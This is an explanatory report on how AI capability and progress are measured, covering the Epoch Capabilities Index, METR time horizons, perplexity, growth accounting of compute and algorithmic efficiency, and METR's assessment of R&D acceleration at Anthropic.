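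Astra's solutions are strong evidence that it can do more than repeat answers from its training data, since no answers existed. But they don't show how original its ideas were. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to known methods can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to judge whether a proof contains an important new idea.

The results are also weak evidence of ability outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof, which gives developers a reliable way to train models on huge numbers of practice problems. According to eWeek, the AI critic Gary Marcus contrasts this with cancer research and military strategy, where such feedback is rarely available. Even within mathematics, the benchmark covers only part of the work, because Bloom had already chosen the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often harder than answering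 it.

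## Turning many test scores into one capability scale

Combining many benchmarks into one scale avoids the narrowness and saturation of individual tests, as long as models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Deciding what a step on the combined scale means is much harder.

### Why scores on different benchmarks correlate

A model that does well in mathematics contests usually also does well on science questions and programming tests. One reason is that these tests draw on the same skills, such as following instructions and reasoning through several steps. Another is that developers improve many skills at once when they train a model with more compute and better data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the main pattern in models' benchmark scores correlated with the logarithm of training compute.

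Statisticians call the shared part of such scores a general factor. IQ is an estimate of the general factor in human cognitive tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for one in AI benchmark scores and found that two components explained most of the variation. The larger component is roughly general capability. The other is high for models that are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because this profile is so common among Claude models.

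A general factor describes a pattern across a particular set of models and tests. It doesn't mean that each model has a single ability that produces all its scores. Part of the pattern may reflect only a shared upward trend, since newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Comparing models released within the same few months is a stricter check because it reduces the effect of that trend.

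The pattern of correlations also depends on who takes the tests. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that if humans took AI benchmarks or AI models took IQ tests, the scores would still correlate, but much less strongly. A model can therefore rank high on an AI scale without having the mix of skills that a very able person would have. For example, it can earn a gold-medal score in mathematics and still misread a clock.

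### Deriving the ECI

Ho and colleagues work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the study. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a score depends on how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is, and that it rises with capability along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Ho and colleagues put the gap between capability and difficulty into this function:

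score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A small gain in capability raises the score more on a steeper benchmark.

Steepness depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well but gives little information about others. If their difficulty varies a lot, the test works over a wider range of capability but has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

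Reversing the equation turns a score into a capability:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

Suppose two models take a benchmark with a steepness of a = 1, and one scores 88% and the other 27%. The stronger model is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above the benchmark's difficulty. The weaker one is about 1 unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. The models are about 3 units apart. If the steepness were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

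The method can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a hard benchmark have a steepness of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. If a new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 4. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although the whole comparison depends on the middle model's two scores.

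Nobody knows the difficulties or the steepness in advance. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. They left out models with three or fewer results. A program then adjusted every C, D and a to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values. There were about 250 unknowns, with roughly five scores for each. According to Epoch AI, the published index now uses 41 benchmarks.

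The data don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. The predicted scores would be the same if every C and D rose by 10, because the gaps between them wouldn't change, or if every C and D doubled and every a halved. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 can't meaningfully be called 25% more capable than one with 120.

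One ECI value can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, has an ECI of about 142. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest for strong high-school students, and 19% on FrontierMath.

The method predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 across benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some of its errors reveal the strengths and weaknesses of particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

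Small differences between models' scores mean little. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, but their 90% intervals overlap (145.3 to 148.5 and 142.6 to 147.3). The weighting is also partly arbitrary, because each benchmark enters the calculation as one average score. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding data.

### From test scores to hours

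METR's time horizon uses nearly the same equation:

P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. The logarithm of h replaces capability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty directly, by timing people, while the ECI infers it from the models' scores.

If a = 1 and the logarithms are natural, the equation simplifies to P = h / (h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance for a one-hour task and a 20% chance for a four-hour task.

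Because of the logarithms, steady gains in score become exponential gains in hours. Suppose a test has ten tasks that take people 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes, and each model completes every task up to some limit. A model that completes five tasks has a limit of 16 minutes, one that completes six has a limit of 32, and one that completes seven has a limit of 64. Each additional task adds ten points to the score and doubles the limit. On METR's actual tasks, Lewis finds that about six more points correspond to one doubling of the horizon.

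The ECI and the time horizon are also closely related. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts the logarithm of its horizon with an R² of 0.85. On their scale, each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, which would multiply the horizon by about 7.6 each year. The ECI can therefore rise linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially.

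### Order without size

On an interval scale, equal steps in the number mean equal steps in the thing measured. Celsius is one, because going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 30 to 40. Epoch AI describes the ECI similarly, saying that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis argues that neither the ECI nor the time horizon is an interval scale of capability. Either can be used to rank models with reasonable confidence, but the size of the gaps between them depends on choices that cannot be tested against the data.

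Treating hours as units of capability leads to strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would be a larger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Using the horizon for 80% success, the update would be about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe.

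Lewis suggests that hours exaggerate gains because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. METR's own engineers completed maintenance tasks on its code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the baseline. Familiarity with the code probably explains some of the gap, but even if it explained none, few people would call the engineers ten times as capable. Hours are easier to defend as a measure of economic value, since employers pay for work by the hour.

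The size of each step on the ECI scale depends on the logistic curve. With a slope of a = 1, a rise in score from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the first rise would be about one and a half times as large as the second. Both shapes fit the scores about equally well. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that flattens at 0% and 100%, R² changed only from 0.864 to 0.868.

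Enough data can sometimes show which curve fits best. Chess ratings once assumed a bell-shaped spread of performance, but this predicted fewer upsets than occurred, and a logistic curve matched the results better. However, the two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where AI benchmark data are noisy.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because any plausible curve gives much the same long-run picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve once we adjust for difficulty and steepness. It isn't obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all share one. If the curve's shape changed gradually from easier benchmarks to harder ones, steady progress could look like acceleration, or the reverse. Without this assumption, the statistics can only rank the models.

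Making all the benchmarks equally steep would give the unit a clear meaning. With a = 1, each extra unit of capability would multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on every benchmark. But odds of success are not the same as ability. If one student answers six of ten maths questions correctly and another answers four, their odds are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The first student's odds are 2.25 times as high, which doesn't mean that student is 2.25 times as good at maths.

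Researchers design benchmarks around current models, so the mix of benchmarks changes as the models do. If many new benchmarks involve coding, models that are good at coding will rise on the index partly because it now treats coding as a larger part of general capability.

Lewis's argument applies better to fine comparisons than to large ones. He accepts that people can often judge which of two gaps is bigger, even without a proper unit. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 and 0.14 above o3, and no reasonable choice of curve is likely to make the second gap the bigger one. However, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large on the same scale as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people were more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggest that their results for the oldest models may be unreliable, because few benchmarks cover them.

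### Whether progress sped up in 2024

A claim that progress accelerated depends on the size of gaps as well as their order, so it is a good test of how much these objections matter. Epoch AI found that ECI growth nearly doubled in April 2024, using a method from Ho and colleagues that looks for a single bend in the trend. When Ho and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. The acceleration they measured in the real data was a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had set for counting it as detected.

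Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stronger test. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results that came after the data used to fit it. A curve that only fits quirks in past data tends to do badly on this test. The simplest curve was a straight line, others bent at one point or grew steadily steeper, and the most extreme rose towards infinity at a fixed date. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later values. They then repeated the process, adding one observation each time, and judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

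They applied it to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so the study couldn't establish an exact growth rate.

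WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. These three measures are also not fully independent, because the ECI includes some of the benchmarks in the mathematics index.

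Lewis offers another explanation, that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Using Epoch AI's public code, he found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values.

Misjudging a benchmark's steepness could produce a false acceleration. Suppose a model's capability rises by one unit and its score on a benchmark with steepness a = 2 goes from 50% to 88%. Someone who believed a was 1 would calculate a rise of two units. The ECI estimates the steepness of each benchmark, so it makes this mistake only to the extent that its estimates are wrong.

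METR's tasks changed in a similar way. About a quarter of them are very short, single-step software tasks, and most of the rest are longer projects. Lewis finds that the trend bends when models reach a score of about 25%, roughly where they move from the short tasks to the long ones. Small gains in reliability matter more for long tasks. In a ten-step project, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 60%.

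Fitting one curve to both short and long tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on short tasks. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes reduces its estimated horizon by about 25%. The curve becomes steeper to fit the extra successes, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis's explanation also roughly fits the other two measures. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 is 30% to 40% less steep than the later ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that stayed the same throughout, shows no bend. But Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The ECI may have handled the steeper benchmarks correctly, and the older ones may look flatter only because most of the models tested on them scored near the top.

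The best way to decide would be to give models from 2023 to 2026 one fixed set of questions that covers the whole range of difficulty and is equally steep throughout. If the bend remained, a change in the tests could not have caused it. This would require results for individual questions, which Ho and colleagues say are unavailable for many benchmarks.

Comparing reasoning models with other models released in the same months would also help show whether the acceleration is real. If steeper tests caused the bend, both groups should appear to speed up. According to Epoch AI, non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on the ECI, compared with 14 for the frontier since September 2024. That difference would suggest a real acceleration if both groups had taken the same tests over the same period, though the new tests might just suit reasoning models better.

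A third approach would be to simulate models that improve at a constant rate, give them tests that become steeper in 2024 as the real ones did, and run the ECI's method on the results. If the method often showed the rate nearly doubling anyway, the near-doubling found for real models would be much less convincing.

For now, a real acceleration seems more likely than not. If there was none, several methods must have misjudged the tests in the same direction. Lewis himself expects that the bend would still appear with a different curve and would shrink only slightly if the calculation used older benchmarks. The size of the acceleration is much less certain.

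### Two measures of one ability

The choice of scale also affects how much extra computing power seems to help. Fogelson and colleagues show that two reasonable measures of the same ability can give opposite answers. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. The second developer improves more slowly, but it still improves because chips and methods get better for everyone.

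Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and a model fails each step with probability ε. Its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that length.

In the illustration below, both developers start with an error rate of 1% per step. The leader halves its error rate every year, and the follower every two years.

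| Year | Success on a 100-step task: leader | Follower | Steps at 50% success: leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 | 69 |
| 4 | 94% | 78% | 1,100 | 280 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 94% | 17,700 | 1,100 |

On the 100-step task, the gap between the developers grows to 16 points and then shrinks to about 6. Measured by task length, the gap grows the whole time, even though both measures come from the same error rates.

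On any measure with an upper limit, as with the success rate, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks toward zero because both get close to the limit. If a measure has no limit, the gap usually lasts. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, if such a measure grows reasonably regularly, the gap disappears only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

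The same difference applies to returns on spending. Under one well-known scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Halving a 1% error rate would raise success on the 100-step task from 37% to 61%, while halving a 0.01% error rate would raise it from 99% to 99.5%. In both cases, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate would double.

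Neither measure is right for every purpose. A programmer who checks an agent's work every few hours needs it to be reliable only for that long, and will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. A programmer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep benefiting from the expensive model. Stronger chess engines still beat weaker ones, but most people already see little difference between them because even an engine on a cheap phone can defeat the world champion.

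The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that one error ruins the task. Real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, so the exact numbers would differ. The limit also describes the long run, so a leader could stay well ahead for years even on a measure that eventually converges.

### Perplexity

All these scales depend on tasks that somebody chose. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

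Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. For each token in a test passage, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the passage, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

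OpenAI published its results from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column below converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
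|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown new abilities | 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI systems better. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

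Developers can calculate perplexity for weak and strong models alike, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark. But it is less closely linked to particular abilities. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. The model that began to solve open problems had a lower perplexity than earlier models. But newer models usually differ in other ways too, so we cannot tell how much of the new ability came from better prediction.

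Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains from later training. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's chart shows little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though GPT-5 was already about 28 ECI points above GPT-4. So we can't use perplexity to determine whether reasoning models caused a real acceleration in 2024. The chart shows a steep improvement in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

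Perplexity is hard to compare across developers because they divide text into tokens differently. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes the systematic differences that result. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln p over the whole passage is 100 for both. A model that divides the passage into 125 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that divides it into 100 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.00. The same problem could affect OpenAI's chart, since the company changed its tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress over that period.

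Developers can avoid this by measuring error per byte of text, or by using the same tokens and passage. Microsoft took the second approach with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. But few companies are likely to share their private code with competitors, and a public passage could end up in training data.

The choice of text also matters. OpenAI notes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers also objected that good prediction does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts a text well will also predict the mistakes that appear often in it.

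Perplexity also has an interval problem, because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code were 0.60, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed 21% of the avoidable error, and a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44%. If the lowest possible value were 0.30, those figures would be 12% and 15%. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow as models approach the limit, with each small gain corresponding to a larger gain in intelligence.

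## Separating better methods from more resources

Any capability score can rise because of better methods or more resources, and the score alone doesn't show which. Economists have a similar problem when a country's output grows, because the country may have more workers and machines or may be using them better. They use growth accounting, which measures how much of the growth comes from added inputs and attributes the rest to productivity. AI researchers apply the same idea to training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

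### Growth accounting for AI

Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is set at 1 in a base year. If better methods later cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, efficiency rises to 3. A model trained with 500 units of compute then performs as well as a base-year model trained with 1,500 units.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI gives for leading language models since 2020, and efficiency triples. Effective compute grows 15-fold. Simple subtraction can't divide up this gain. From a starting value of 1, compute alone would have added 4 and better methods alone would have added 2, but the total rose by 14. The remaining 8 came from having both at once. Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition:

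ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10

Compute accounts for 1.61/2.71, or about 59%, of the growth. If efficiency grew sixfold instead, compute would account for 1.61/(1.61 + 1.79), or about 47%.

Logarithms also matter when people say that progress has become "three times as fast". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, defined a threefold acceleration as fitting three years of growth in effective compute into one. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, it would then grow 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375-fold, not 45-fold. METR saw signs that some participants had understood the question differently despite this definition.

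Compute growth can be split in the same way. The computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, and their hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9. So about two-thirds of the growth in computing power came from spending more, and a third from getting more computing power per dollar.

The contributions of compute and methods are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests, because researchers need compute to discover better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this link and conclude that the growth of METR's time horizon must be proportional to the growth of compute. Suppose compute growth slows from 5 times a year to about 2.2, which is half the rate in logarithmic terms. If methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow at 70% of its old pace. In the Whitfill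 model, progress would slow to 50% of its old pace, because researchers would also run fewer experiments. Growth accounting describes where past gains came from, but it doesn't show how much would have been lost without one of the inputs.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 3 times a year to 60, partly because they measure different things.

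The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023 on standard tests of text prediction, and fitted a scaling law in which a model's error depends on its size, training data and release year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate covers pretraining, so it omits later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

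A sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI. They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Within one family of models trained in the same way, b stays the same, so the slope of the line gives k. The researchers had enough data for three families, all from Meta's openly released LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Using this value, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Efficiency therefore grew each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

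The result fits reasonably well with other evidence. The best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, so better methods would account for a little over half of that. The remaining 0.25 units would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth in the example above.

The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on k, because k is in an exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year. The LLaMA 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20 times a year, because a lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and methods must explain more. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from 1 to 50 times a year, so methods may have contributed anywhere from none to over 70% of the growth in effective compute.

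Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, estimated more directly how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. For each level on Artificial Analysis's index of test scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average that he weighted by judgement was 60-fold.

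Scher's figures measure how fast others catch up with a result once someone has achieved it. Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out. Scher's estimate also includes the later stages of training, which improved rapidly in those years. It is therefore useful for predicting when a model trained with less compute will match today's best one, but it overstates how much the best models gain from better methods.

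The table shows how the choice of estimate changes the accounting if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from compute | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% | 53% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 37% | 63% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 28% | 72% |

### Methods that work better at scale

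All these estimates assume that an efficiency gain is the same multiple for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed important innovations one at a time from small models, and together those innovations explained a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10.

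Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so a modest advantage in a small experiment becomes enormous in a large model. With this effect included, the team could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain.

Suppose a new design halves the compute needed at 10^18 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 128. A developer that adopts the design once and then only buys more chips will see its measured efficiency gain rise from 2 to 128 without improving its methods again. Growth accounting would attribute that rise to better methods, even though the spending caused it.

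In the equation above, such a design raises k as well as b. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but lacked the data to test it. The finding also means that a university group with small models may have benefited much less from a decade of research than the leading companies have.

### Equal compute per answer and equal cost

Training compute is only one of the resources that can raise a score. A model can also use more compute per answer, by writing out longer reasoning or making several attempts. With the Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its reasoning effort. A new model may therefore score higher than an old one because it used more compute per answer.

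Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer immediately or reason first. Without the extra reasoning, the newer model did somewhat better than its predecessor on math and science tests. Most of the total improvement appeared only when it reasoned at length.

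That result depends partly on the order of the comparison. Suppose an old model scores 20% with short reasoning and 25% with long reasoning, while a new model scores 30% and 60%. If we count the model upgrade first, it adds 10 points and longer reasoning adds 30. If we count longer reasoning first, it adds 5 points and the upgrade adds 35. Both descriptions are correct, because the new model's training taught it to make good use of longer reasoning. Ord's comparison does establish that the gain has a recurring cost, since users pay for longer reasoning with every question, whereas better training is a one-time expense.

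Moving compute to a new use can also cause a burst of progress that can't last. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If that share rose from 1% to 50% over two years while total compute grew fivefold a year, the compute for reinforcement learning would grow 1,250-fold. After that, it could grow little faster than total compute.

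Comparing models at equal cost covers all of these resources at once. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI on the price of running benchmarks on different models. For tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the fivefold rate, a task that cost $100 would cost $4 two years later.

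Some of this decline came from cheaper hardware, and some from competition, since a developer can cut its profit margin without improving anything. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open models, which many companies can run and sell. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3 times a year, close to the estimate for training, although this figure measures the cost of running a model.

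Prices can only be tracked for a level of performance that some model has already reached. The best scores kept rising during the same period partly because people were willing to pay for more expensive models. If the cost of a fixed score falls while the cost of the best score rises, both better methods and more spending are contributing.

### Output per researcher

Even an efficiency gain that owes nothing to compute may come from more resources, in the form of more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write this as:

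Growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed near 35% a year for decades, but sustaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one was contributing less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year even though the growth rate held steady.

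The same could be happening in AI. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025. If algorithmic efficiency improved at a constant rate while the number of researchers doubled, output per researcher halved. New staff don't all work on research, and experiments also need compute, so the decline may be smaller. But steady progress in methods isn't evidence that it is getting easier, and it could slow quickly if hiring stopped.

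An acceleration is therefore more surprising than it may sound, because it requires inputs either to grow even faster than before or to become much more productive. AI itself is the obvious candidate for making them more productive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders usually can't test whether progress comes from better methods or more resources, because companies keep data on their compute and research private. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

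Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, past estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and records of how much its staff used AI. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

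The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR plotted each model's score against time. For models never released to the public, it used the date when most employees gained access. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

Unreleased models affect this result considerably. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

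The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not fully agree.

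When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, in which case part of its speed-up was catching up and would end once it drew level with its rivals. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

### Compute and the Mythos jump

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but METR found no increase in the rate of growth that would explain the acceleration.

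If compute kept growing at the same rate, progress in methods must have sped up by much more than total progress did. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency grows threefold, and capability rises with the natural logarithm of effective compute. That logarithm normally grows by 2.71 a year, with compute contributing 1.61 and methods 1.10. If total progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, the logarithm grows by 5.15 a year. Compute still contributes 1.61, so methods have to contribute 3.54, which is more than three times their old pace and equals an efficiency gain of about 34-fold a year. Anthropic's actual rates may differ, but whatever the mix, the larger compute's usual share of progress, the more methods have to speed up.

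Claude Mythos Preview, a large model from the first half of 2026, was a big step up from its predecessor, but its size may explain the gain. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that it brought at least half a year of normal progress in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that it costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. A jump in size brings future gains forward, but a company can't keep repeating it at that pace. Todd considered this explanation more plausible at the time than the idea that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive.

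Toby Ord makes a similar objection to METR's estimate, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. If Mythos was a one-off jump from a bigger training run, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. This need not contradict METR's finding on compute. A company that increases its training compute 25-fold once every two years averages fivefold growth a year, but progress will look much faster than usual if the measurement starts just before the jump.

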